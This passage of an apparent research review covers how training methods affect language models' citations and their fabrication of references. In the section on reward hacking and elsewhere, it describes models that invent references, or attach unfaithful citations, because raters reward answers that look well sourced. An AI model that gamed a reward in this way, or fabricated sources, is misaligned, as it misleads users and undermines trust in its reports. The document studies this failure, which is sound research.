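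Two other methods from this period show similar gains. Ye and colleagues' AGREE, built on Google's PaLM 2, reached an F1 of 75.1% on ASQA, according to Aly and colleagues. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 models trained on ChatGPT's answers, which still performed worse than ChatGPT. They then trained the models with separate rewards for correct answers and for supportive, relevant citations. The models then matched ChatGPT and in some cases surpassed it. They report that separate rewards worked better than one overall reward on almost every measure.

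### A supervised method that makes its own data

CaLF, the method of Aly and colleagues, needs only four example answers with correct citations. It also needs a larger set of questions, each with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question from retrieved passages. A program creates more versions by swapping some of the citations.
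2. A checking model estimates each answer's citation recall, citation precision and correctness. Only answers that pass a threshold on all three stay in the training set.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on these answers and the four originals.
4. The new model writes the next round of answers. The cycle stops when the share of answers that pass no longer rises.

Step 3 uses a weighted form of the usual loss:

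*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | question, passages, earlier tokens)

The weight *w*ₜ runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much token *y*ₜ contributed to the checking model's judgment that the passage supports the sentence. In a sentence stating that Wright King played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, the tokens of the actor's name get large weights and "was" gets a small one. Citation numbers always get a weight of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so much of the training goes to words that don't affect whether the answer is true.

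MistralOrca, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached a citation F1 of 55.6% on ASQA with prompting. Fine-tuning on the four examples alone raised it to 62.6%, and CaLF raised it to 81.5%. Correctness changed little, from 40.2% to 41.7%. On ELI5, citation F1 rose from 43.3% to 73.1%, while correctness fell from 20.8% to 18.4%.

An ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time, shows that both the filtered answers and the weights helped:

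| Training, tested on ASQA | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Without either part | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| With filtered answers | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| With filtered answers and token weights | 84.1% | 83.8% |

The skill also carried over to new subjects, as you would expect if the model had learned a procedure rather than a set of facts. A model trained with ELI5 questions scored 79.5% on ASQA, almost as high as one trained with ASQA questions. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with a model trained with ASQA questions scoring 57.3% on ELI5, against 73.1% for one trained with ELI5 questions. The ASQA passages come from Wikipedia, while the ELI5 passages come from a much messier collection of web pages.

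Aly and colleagues tried four different checking models in step 2. The one that ALCE uses for grading produced the highest F1, 81.9%, even though two of the other three did better on a separate test of checking. The best performer on that test produced 77.7%. A model can apparently learn which errors the grader misses, so scores may be a few points too high when the same checker selects the training data and grades the output.

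### Newer data and a different kind of marker

In A3, GPT-4 writes a question and a cited answer from a group of related Wikipedia passages, and a program adds irrelevant passages as distractions. A filter discards examples with a citation F1 below 90%, which leaves 13,225 of 31,823. For preference optimisation, a program makes bad answers by adding, removing or changing citations in good ones. It also pairs good answers with ones that a language model wrote from the irrelevant passages alone. In the Maugham example, the bad answer gives Syrie Maugham's age.

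On ASQA, Mistral 7B trained this way reached a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 87.0%, compared with 73.0% and 76.5% for GPT-4 with prompting. But A3's filter uses ALCE's own grading model, the same overlap that inflated CaLF's score. Wang and colleagues tried another filter, and the results barely changed. That isn't very reassuring, because the resulting dataset had 14,790 examples instead of 14,500, and the new filter may have been applied only to the small part drawn from scientific papers.

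Learning to ignore distractions also made the model more accurate. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 17.3% to 35.8%, and preference optimisation raised it to 50.0%. This is some of the better evidence that citation training can improve factuality when the documents are in the input. On ASQA the gain was much smaller, from 27.2% to 32.5%, and GPT-4 scored 41.3%.

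In an ordinary language model, the citation marker for passage 3 starts with the same internal vector whatever the passage contains. C2-Cite replaces that vector with the average of the vectors for the passage's tokens. When the model is about to cite, it compares its current internal state with each passage's vector and picks the closest match. Yu and colleagues tested this on three machine-made datasets of increasing quality, all from an earlier project, SynSciQA. The table gives citation F1 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over the three ALCE sets.

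| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | C2-Cite |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 35.3% | – |
| SynSciQA | 19.7% | 44.8% |
| SynSciQA+ | 25.6% | 46.6% |
| SynSciQA++ | 32.8% | 53.2% |

Better data helped in both columns, but ordinary fine-tuning on even the best dataset left the model worse at citing than it had been with a prompt. Huang, Feng and colleagues began with a base model that could barely follow the instruction. This model had already been through general post-training, so it had more citing ability to lose. A developer with a modern assistant also starts from a post-trained model, so the large gains over base models are a poor guide to what citation data would do for that assistant.

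Changing the method raised scores more than changing the data did. Moving from the worst dataset to the best added 13 points with ordinary fine-tuning, while switching to C2-Cite added at least 20 points on every dataset. When Yu and colleagues removed only the passage vectors, F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3% to 48.8%. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA++ gave more correct answers when they removed the citations from the training examples. They suspect that citation markers disrupt patterns the model learned in pretraining.

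Even the example they chose to print contains a doubtful citation. When asked why polar bears live in the north and penguins in the south, C2-Cite correctly cites a passage about penguins having no land predators. But for its next claim, that penguins' hunting methods suit Antarctic conditions, it cites a passage whose printed extract contains only the statement that the two animals never meet.

### Finding the source and choosing it

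Training a model to use its passages cannot help much if the right passage is missing. Aly and colleagues show this with biographies, using FActScore (described earlier). Compared with fine-tuning on the four examples, CaLF raised citation recall from 69.3% to 92.7%, but FActScore only from 78.7 to 83.4. They then made the model decline whenever none of the retrieved passages had the person's name as its title. This rule raised the FActScore of the model fine-tuned on the four examples from 78.7 to 86.1, a larger gain than CaLF alone gave, and raised CaLF's to 88.9. Some of this gain may come from how FActScore treats refusals, but the rule takes almost no effort to add.

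People rated how informative the ELI5 answers were, and CaLF averaged 3.3 out of 5 while the simpler model averaged 4.13. The search often returned poor passages for these questions. CaLF used only what was in them, while the simpler model presumably filled the gaps from memory. A user who wants every claim to have a source may prefer CaLF's answers, but they were less useful.

Saxena and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval more broadly. Adding retrieval raised their F1 measure on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, from 27% to 77% for models that cite as they write. They describe the gains from fine-tuning as incremental. But the fine-tuned systems were existing models with different training sets, and one was built on a much smaller and older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

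A reinforcement-learning experiment separates the two effects more neatly. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recover citations that the authors of published papers had made. The model has to search for the documents itself, but it can only choose a paper that its search has returned, so it can't invent one. Training works as follows:

1. The model receives a passage from a computer-science paper with one citation removed.
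2. It may take up to five actions, such as searching the index Semantic Scholar, inspecting a result or choosing a paper.
3. It makes eight separate attempts at each passage. An attempt earns 1 if the model chooses the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse ones less probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

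Step 4 uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which usually scores each attempt as

*A* = (*r* − mean)/standard deviation

where *r* is the attempt's reward. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the passage teaches the model nothing.

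Choi and colleagues trained on only 350 passages and tested on 299 from later papers.

| System | Search returned the cited paper | Chose it when returned | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result for a fixed query | 35.5% | – | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

The overall score is the product of the other two. If training had improved only the search, the model would have scored 0.681 × 0.842, or about 57%. If it had improved only the choice, the score would have been about 51%. So roughly four fifths of the gain came from searching better. The model also improved from 42.9% to 54.1% on biomedical passages, although it had trained only on computer science.

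Some larger models did better without this training. Gemma 4 31B, an open model with about eight times as many parameters, scored 72.0%, but gpt-oss-20b, another larger open model, scored only 49.7%. Choi and colleagues left out hard cases by keeping only citations that a simple search could find among its top 20 results. The test gives credit only for the paper originally cited, even if another paper supports the claim equally well or the original citation was careless. The team did not train a supervised version on successful searches, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

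### What expert checking adds

FRONT, CaLF and A3 relied mainly on answers that language models wrote and programs filtered. For HAGRID, an older dataset, a language model wrote answers from supplied passages, but people then judged whether each answer was informative and whether its sources supported it. Two teams compared HAGRID with other training data. The table gives citation F1, calculated in the first two rows from the recall and precision that Wang and colleagues report.

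| Model and training data | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,214 HAGRID examples | 50.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 13,225 A3 examples | 79.9% | 40.3% |
| MistralOrca, 335 HAGRID examples | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| MistralOrca, four examples from the other ALCE set | 71.7% | 40.4% |
| MistralOrca, CaLF starting from four HAGRID examples | 80.0% | 54.6% |

HAGRID came last in both comparisons. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because Wang and colleagues found that gains flattened after about 5,000 examples, and in Aly and colleagues' test four examples beat 335. The results show that human involvement does not guarantee good training data. But the datasets also differ in their questions, the style of their answers and how strictly they were filtered, so the results don't show that human checking is useless.

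Experiments with filters come closer to isolating the effect of checking sources. Huang, Feng and colleagues trained one model on all their examples and another on only those that passed their filter. The second model cited better on all three ALCE datasets, despite training on fewer examples. Wang and colleagues varied the strictness of A3's filter and found that only a high threshold helped. Both filters were automated, but Huang, Feng and colleagues had trained theirs on human judgments of whether citations supported their claims, so a modest amount of human labelling can influence a much larger dataset.

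Programs still miss many examples with insufficient support. Three undergraduates looked at 100 examples from A3's data and judged that the sources gave sufficient support in only 78%, even though every example should have passed a 90% filter. Experts could remove the examples that programs miss. Aly and colleagues' test of checking models gives some reason to think this would help. Among the checkers other than the one ALCE uses for grading, better checkers produced models that cited better, with F1 rising from 72.5% to 77.7%.

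The benefit of expert checking might be largest in technical fields. When Wang and colleagues made examples from scientific papers, using a cheaper model than GPT-4, only 6% passed the filter (1,275 of 19,924), compared with 42% for Wikipedia. Either most of the scientific examples were bad or the filter misjudged them, and an expert would help in both cases. Huang, Wu and colleagues used ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialist fields, only to test their models. None of these experiments isolates the effect of expert checking, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

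### Citations attached after the answer

A model can score well on citation precision and recall without having relied on the passages it cites. Some systems write an answer from memory and only then search for something to cite. Huang, Feng and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT. Citation F1 on ELI5 was 14.6%, compared with 48.2% when ChatGPT had the passages while writing. But the answers from memory contained more of the expected claims, 18.8% compared with 12.5%.

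Saxena and colleagues found the opposite for citations. On ALCE, their more elaborate systems for adding citations after writing, which search repeatedly and verify what they find, reached an F1 of 42%, compared with 21% for systems that cite while writing. Adding citations later can evidently work well if the search is good enough. But Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, because the model wrote the claim before it was given the source.

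Training a model to ground its answers does not necessarily solve this problem. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which was specially trained to cite supplied documents. In the planting test described earlier, 57% of its citations moved when the altered passages were relevant to the question, compared with 12% when the passages were random. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it has the model write the answer once without citations and then again with them.

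Khan and Bhuyan tested whether reinforcement learning changes this habit. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. All four models received the same passages. Across four sets of questions, the agents' rates of moving a citation differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was for the worse, with an agent called R-Search moving citations 3 points more often on questions about web pages. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents also could not search during the test, although they had been trained to do so.

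Their control condition shows how this kind of test can mislead. In one version, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, then counted how often the passage appeared anywhere in the new answer. It appeared in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them, because they had chosen passages that the model was already citing. The high rate with planted words therefore doesn't show that those words caused the model to cite the passage.

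A reward that ignores citations gives a model little reason to improve them. *MCite-RL*, which trains models to answer questions from visual documents, shows this for precision: *MCite-RL* (2026) reports that precision rose slightly under a reward without a citation term and then levelled off, but kept improving when the reward included one. Other projects have added such terms. *FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for identifying and correcting its own citation errors. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with

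*R* = 0.6 × citation F1 + 0.4 × format score

An agent with an F1 of 50% and perfect formatting earns 0.70, slightly more than one with an F1 of 80% and a format score of 50%, which earns 0.68. The judge that rates support may also count a claim as fully supported when the source backs most of it, so a small invented detail can go unpenalized.

These rewards depend on whether the cited passage supports the answer, so a citation attached afterwards scores as well as one the model relied on. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it an unverified assumption that cited documents influenced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest building their test into training. Trainers would plant a few words from the model's answer in a passage it did not cite, ask again, and penalise the model if the citation moved. Khan and Bhuyan have not tried this, and a model could learn to ignore planted words without relying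 any more on the passages it cites.

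## Comparisons of released models before and after fine-tuning

In the controlled experiments, researchers trained the models themselves and chose what differed between them. Researchers can also compare a released model with the model it was fine-tuned from by asking both the same questions. This costs much less than training and covers models that people use. But the two models usually differ in several ways, so a change in their references reflects the whole training recipe.

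### Seven scientific models and their parents

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, used this design to examine whether training on scientific text makes models more reliable. Their test, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, each about one concept, split equally among five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. They took the concepts for the first four fields, such as silver nanoparticles and the gig economy, from review papers with more than 100 citations, and those for arts and humanities from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

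Each model first wrote a 200-word paragraph about the concept without naming any studies. It then received its paragraph back, with two example references to show the format and a request for references that support the paragraph. The prompts included no documents.

The researchers tested 18 models, including seven scientific models. They compared each scientific model with its parent, a general-purpose model it was built from. The parents had already been through ordinary post-training, so the comparison shows how scientific training changes an assistant.

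To score the references, they devised a measure called CiteVal. If an answer contains *n* references and *v* of them exist, then

precision = *v*/*n*

recall = min(*v*/*M*, 1)

CiteVal = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

*M* is 5, the median number of references across all models and prompts. Suppose an answer has eight references, of which three exist. Precision is 3/8, recall is 3/5, and CiteVal is 0.46. If another answer has only one reference, and it exists, precision is 1, recall is 1/5, and CiteVal is 0.33. The first answer scores higher despite containing five fabricated references, because CiteVal depends on how many existing references a model supplies as well as how rarely it fabricates references.

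The table gives each parent's average first and the scientific model's second. "No answer" is the number of prompts, out of 2,500, on which the model declined or gave nothing the program could read as a reference.

| Parent and scientific model | CiteVal | References per prompt | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, SciTulu 7B | 0.059, 0.013 | 1.1, 0.2 | 1,223, 91 |
| Tulu 2 70B, SciTulu 70B | 0.300, 0.177 | 5.1, 2.1 | 7, 7 |
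| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenScholar 8B | 0.400, 0.327 | 9.3, 5.7 | 5, 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciLitLLM 7B | 0.250, 0.212 | 8.0, 5.6 | 1, 230 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SciLitLLM 14B | 0.323, 0.278 | 5.7, 5.5 | 1, 40 |
| Qwen3 8B, S1-Base 8B | 0.274, 0.164 | 12.5, 5.9 | 3, 110 |
| Qwen3 32B, S1-Base 32B | 0.373, 0.231 | 7.7, 5.7 | 3, 304 |

CiteVal fell in all seven pairs. S1-Base 32B scored below Qwen3 8B, a general model a quarter of its size. The smallest Tulu models often just copied the two example references from the prompt. The researchers counted those answers as containing no references, but not as refusals.

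Every scientific model also gave fewer references than its parent, which can lower CiteVal by itself. When no more than five references exist, the formula simplifies to 2*v*/(*n* + 5), where *n* is the number of references given and *v* is the number that exist. As a rough calculation, if every answer had the average number of references, Llama 3.1's score of 0.400 would mean that about 2.9 of its 9.3 references existed, or 31%. OpenScholar's score of 0.327 would mean about 1.75 of 5.7, also 31%.

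By the same calculation, the share of references that exist barely changed in four of the seven pairs and fell in the other three. The largest drop was from 31% for Qwen3 32B to 22% for S1-Base 32B. The calculation is crude because the number of references varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Still, it suggests that in several pairs scientific training made the model cite less without making a larger share of its references false. There is no sign that it made the references more reliable in any pair.

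The checking program looked up each DOI or title in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and accepted a reference if the titles were at least 90% similar. One person then hand-checked 115 references from the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and SciTulu 7B. The program had classified 90% of them correctly, but had accepted eight fabricated references and rejected three real ones. With a threshold of 80%, it would have accepted 24 fabricated ones.

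The program ignores authors, venues and years, so it would accept a real title credited to the wrong people. It also doesn't test whether a work supports the paragraph. In the hand check, 10 of the 35 existing references were off topic, all of them in arts and humanities.

### Factual accuracy and assertive wording

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also split the paragraphs into claims and checked them against the review papers, using a version of FActScore. The share of supported claims fell by 2 to 7 percentage points in five pairs and hardly changed in the two Tulu pairs. Scores on a second measure, which checks claims against web search results, fell for SciLitLLM 7B, rose for OpenScholar and hardly changed for SciTulu 70B. The researchers did not run it on the other pairs.

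Both measures are questionable. When people judged 958 of the claims, their verdicts agreed with the first measure barely more often than chance. Their verdicts agreed better with the second measure, but the judges had used the same search results as that measure. Facebook was the most common source of those results for arts and humanities.

The researchers describe the scientific models as more assertive in their wording but less confident internally. They rated wording with a program that scores certainty from 1 to 6, and measured internal confidence by the average log probability that a model gave to the tokens it wrote. Both differences appear when all the scientific models are pooled, but not in every pair. Wording became more assertive in four pairs and less assertive in two. Confidence fell in the four smaller pairs and rose in the three larger ones. Only SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B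 became both more assertive and less confident. The largest shift in wording was only from 4.85 to 4.91.

They attribute this to the models learning the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. This could also help explain references that look right but don't exist, though the evidence for a link between style and fabrication is weak because assertive wording had almost no correlation with CiteVal or any other measure in the study.

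### From base model to assistant

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied the step in which a base model becomes an assistant, which comes before the further training that produces scientific models. Naboulsi used twelve released checkpoints, or saved copies, from three models: OLMo 2 13B, Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B. Each model has a base checkpoint, one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference optimisation and a final one after post-training. Naboulsi preregistered the study, filing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

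The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third about real but obscure works cited only 2 to 49 times, and a third about works that do not exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched several databases for similar titles and rejected any question that closely matched a real work. Each checkpoint answered all 900 questions from memory under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers.

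On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final ones. Base models rarely gave references, and an answer without any counts as containing no fabrication. Naboulsi had also planned to count misattributions, but the automatic judge recorded none because it was instructed not to assess whether a work supports the claim. The table covers all questions and prompts.

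| Model and measure | Base | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, answers with references | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B, answers with a fabrication | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B, answers with references | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, answers with a fabrication | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B, answers with references | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
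| Tülu 3 70B, answers with a fabrication | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Dividing the second row for each model by the first gives the share of citing answers that contain a fabrication. From the base to the final checkpoint, this share goes from about 62% to 64% for OLMo 2, stays at about 48% for the larger Tülu 3 and rises from about 44% to 66% for the smaller one. In two of the three models, post-training made the model cite far more often but hardly changed how often a citing answer contained a fabrication. The comparison is imperfect because base models may have cited mainly on easier questions. Even so, the rise from 4.8% to 56.7% doesn't show a tenfold loss of accuracy. When a base model gives no reference, it is usually failing to follow the prompt, which can look like caution.

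Most of the increase was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation added to it, and the last stage added almost nothing. A later stage can make a model's ordinary factual claims more accurate while doing little for its references. Becker and colleagues tested checkpoints of the newer OLMo 3 7B and found that preference optimisation increased both supported claims and refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims with support.

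### What the prompt asks for

All four prompts begin with the same question, and one contains nothing else. Another asks for at least two academic citations. A third asks for at least three detailed paragraphs but does not mention sources. The last tells the model to say when it is not certain that a source exists, because uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.

For post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains a small part of the effect. For base checkpoints, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped giving references.

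Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base model Qwen2.5-72B. The result for post-trained models hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-72B behaved like an assistant, going from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Apparently one can't assume that a model labelled "base" will rarely cite.

The increase to 73.7% also depends on the counting method. An answer is counted if it contains even one fabricated reference, so answers with more references are more likely to be counted. If each reference had an independent 50% chance of being fabricated, 50% of answers with one reference would be counted and 75% of answers with two, even though the model would be equally reliable in both cases. When Naboulsi controlled for the number of references, the difference between how post-trained and base models responded to the request became much smaller but did not disappear.

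The next table shows the share of answers with a fabrication by type of question, with base and post-trained checkpoints combined.

| Question about | No instruction | Long answer | At least two citations | May express uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 13.8% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 30.3% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| A work that does not exist | 55.0% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

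Requesting citations increased invented references most for well-known works, where one would expect models to have the least need to invent them. This is probably because each question is about one work but the prompt asks for at least two references, so a model that recalls the right work still has to find another. Training examples with a fixed number of references per answer could teach models to invent references for the same reason.

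Adding one sentence that allowed models to express uncertainty, with no training, reduced fabrications in every row, and by about three quarters on works that do not exist. It also reduced the share of all answers with any references from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the share that cited something and contained no detected fabrication from roughly 34% to 21%. This is the familiar trade-off between reliability and informativeness. The sentence helped some checkpoints much more than others.

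### How reliable the judge was

Naboulsi first had a program look up each reference in scholarly and legal databases. The program's results matched Naboulsi's labels for only 46% of a sample of 50 references. A language model with web search then reviewed every reference that the program had not confirmed.

With this judge, agreement on the 50 references rose to 96%. But 88% of them were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. A second sample of 150 was chosen to include more fabrications. On that sample, the system was right 72% of the time after weighting, compared with 55% for always answering "real". About a fifth of the references it called fabricated were real. Naboulsi labelled both samples alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

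The second sample also included 20 references that the program had confirmed, and 8 of them were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore sent 6,852 of the confirmed references to the judge, which rejected 27% of them. The figures above include this correction. Without it, the gap between asking for citations and asking for a long answer shrinks from 28 points to 13. The gap is still clear, but its size depends heavily on the checking method.

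The judge also became stricter partway through the run. The share of references it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of references was almost the same. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some stages of training more than others, so the differences between stages are more reliable than the rates.

### Reward hacking and other explanations

If raters prefer answers with references but don't look the references up, a model could learn to invent them. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. Unlike the guessing incentive, it comes from rewarding answers that look well sourced.

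Naboulsi predicted that if the reward-hacking account were right, post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure works, where the model is unlikely to recall the real reference and has the strongest incentive to invent one. The study did not find this. With twelve checkpoints, the odds of a fabrication rose an estimated 9% more per stage on obscure works than on well-known ones (95% interval −2% to 21%). The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this result alone was inconclusive. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detection was 83% and the estimate was −7% (−14% to 1%). Any reward hacking was probably a general habit of citing rather than one concentrated on hard questions.

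The timing doesn't support reward hacking either. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, in which nobody scores the model's answers. This follows from the imitation argument if the training examples contain references that the base model can't recall. A reward for references could enter at the next stage, preference optimisation. The share of answers with references rose by roughly 20 points in each model at that stage, but the share of those answers with a fabrication rose by only 3 to 6 points. One would expect this if raters liked references and didn't check them, although other changes at that stage could have had the same effect.

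To see whether a careless rater would favour the assistants, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference therefore came almost entirely from the number of citations. The experiment shows that such a reward would favour more citations, but no developer is known to have trained a model with this rater.

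Studies disagree about whether human raters prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on answers from AI systems with web search, users did prefer them. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, were less influenced by the number of citations and clearly preferred correctly attributed ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations from more varied sources and marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The choice of raters may matter a lot, which is an argument for employing experts as raters as well as writers.

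The most direct test of reward hacking is to change the reward. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes such a test for general factual errors. Standard preference optimisation often increased hallucination, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. A version that also accounted for factual correctness reduced it in all seven models, for example from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B. So the choice of reward can clearly affect factual errors. Changing the reward and measuring invented references would give much better evidence about reward hacking than comparing checkpoints, but Naboulsi did not change any model's training.

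Instruction-following is a simpler explanation. A model that does what the user asks will invent some references when it has to supply them from memory, even if no rater rewarded it for inventing them. This fits the increase at the supervised stage, the strong response to a request for two citations, and the equally strong response to permission to express uncertainty. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the main cause but, as Naboulsi acknowledges, does not rule out compliance. Developers can also train models to be cautious. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave far fewer references per answer than other models and had the lowest fabrication rates.

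Forgetting during fine-tuning may add to the problem. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B on the same kind of unfinished sentence about the area of a place. The base model completed 88% correctly, compared with 58% for the instruction-tuned model. For Gemma 2 27B the gap was only 8 points, so the loss seems to depend on the training recipe. Forgetting could help explain why a smaller share of S1-Base 32B's references exist. It explains less about OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, where the share of answers with citations that contained a fabrication hardly changed.

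After post-training, a model's internal states can still differ between real and fabricated references. Naboulsi trained a probe on the internal states of Tülu 3 8B as the model processed its own references. Given one real and one fabricated reference from questions the probe had not seen, the probe picked out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance. Developers may therefore need to use a model's own real and fabricated references, rather than general true and false statements, to teach it when to withhold a reference.

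### Scientific text is not citation-grounded text

Neither study isolates the effect of source-tracked data. Naboulsi compared stages of post-training, and the datasets used at each stage differ in much more than their references. To isolate source tracking, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same answers, naming checked sources in only one copy's training data. None of the pairs in SciFactCheck was trained this way. Their developers started from different parent models and used different training methods, datasets and mixtures.

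The scientific models were trained on large amounts of specialist text. S1-Base, for example, was further pretrained on 170 million scientific papers, and SciLitLLM on textbooks and journal articles. Scientific papers contain many references, but nobody has checked at that scale whether each reference supports the sentence it follows, so the papers don't count as citation-grounded data. Abu Ahmad and colleagues list the names and sizes of the training sets but not how much of the text ties claims to checked sources. Their results are therefore a reason not to assume that a scientific corpus improves references, but they provide little evidence about the effect of careful source checking.

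OpenScholar's training comes closest to the kind in question, because its developers built it to write from retrieved papers, but SciFactCheck tested it without giving it any papers. Such training looks much more effective when the model is given the passages. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), fine-tuning Mistral-7B on answers that cite numbered passages reduced its hallucination rate from 7.8% to 1.0%, as measured by an automatic checker.

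## Fabrication rates in deployed systems and published papers

The experiments above test how particular kinds of training affect a model. In 2026, several teams instead measured how often the assistants people use invent references, and how many of those references end up in print. Their rates for assistants range from a fraction of 1% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked for and how they checked the answers. For comparison, Naboulsi cites a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented.

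### Assistants answering from memory

*GhostCite*, the February audit, covers 13 models and 40 fields of computer science. The team gave each model a field and an example paper, and told it to return exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, with no apologies and no empty list. A program then searched for each title in two scholarly databases and on the open web, and rejected it if the best match was less than 90% similar. It rejected 50% of the 331,809 references. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate (14%) and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest (95%). The team checked 400 rejected references by hand and agreed with the program on 392. The models weren't allowed to decline, and the team calls its rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use.

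In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, from March, Naser asked ten cheaper models for at least eight papers on each of about 100 topics and told them to cite only papers they were confident existed. A program scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record. With scores below 80 counted as fabrications, the fabrication rate per reference ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

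That threshold is too strict. An AI model with web search looked up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. If scores of 65 or more count as real, the range shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate across all models falls from 42% to 17%. But Naser reports rates of 74% for prompts asking for recent papers and 55% for those asking for seminal ones. Both are well above the overall 42%, so that figure probably includes the easier prompts in which models picked papers from a supplied list. The headline rates could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how often models invent references when citing from memory.

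Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because 3,030 answers in a control condition contained none. But Naser had instructed the models in that condition not to cite anything. In Naboulsi's experiment, post-trained models fabricated references in about a third of their answers when the prompt contained only a question.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test from September. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models to supply it, with an identifier. They then searched four indexes for each title and reviewed the near matches by hand. The fabrication rate was 55% across all 24,518 responses and 35% for the five models released in 2026.

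Naming the one reference that belongs in a passage is harder than naming any eight papers on a topic. It may have been impossible for 50 of the 69 passages, because the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself fabricated, and perhaps no real paper supports the claim. The models rarely reproduced those printed fabrications and instead made up new ones.

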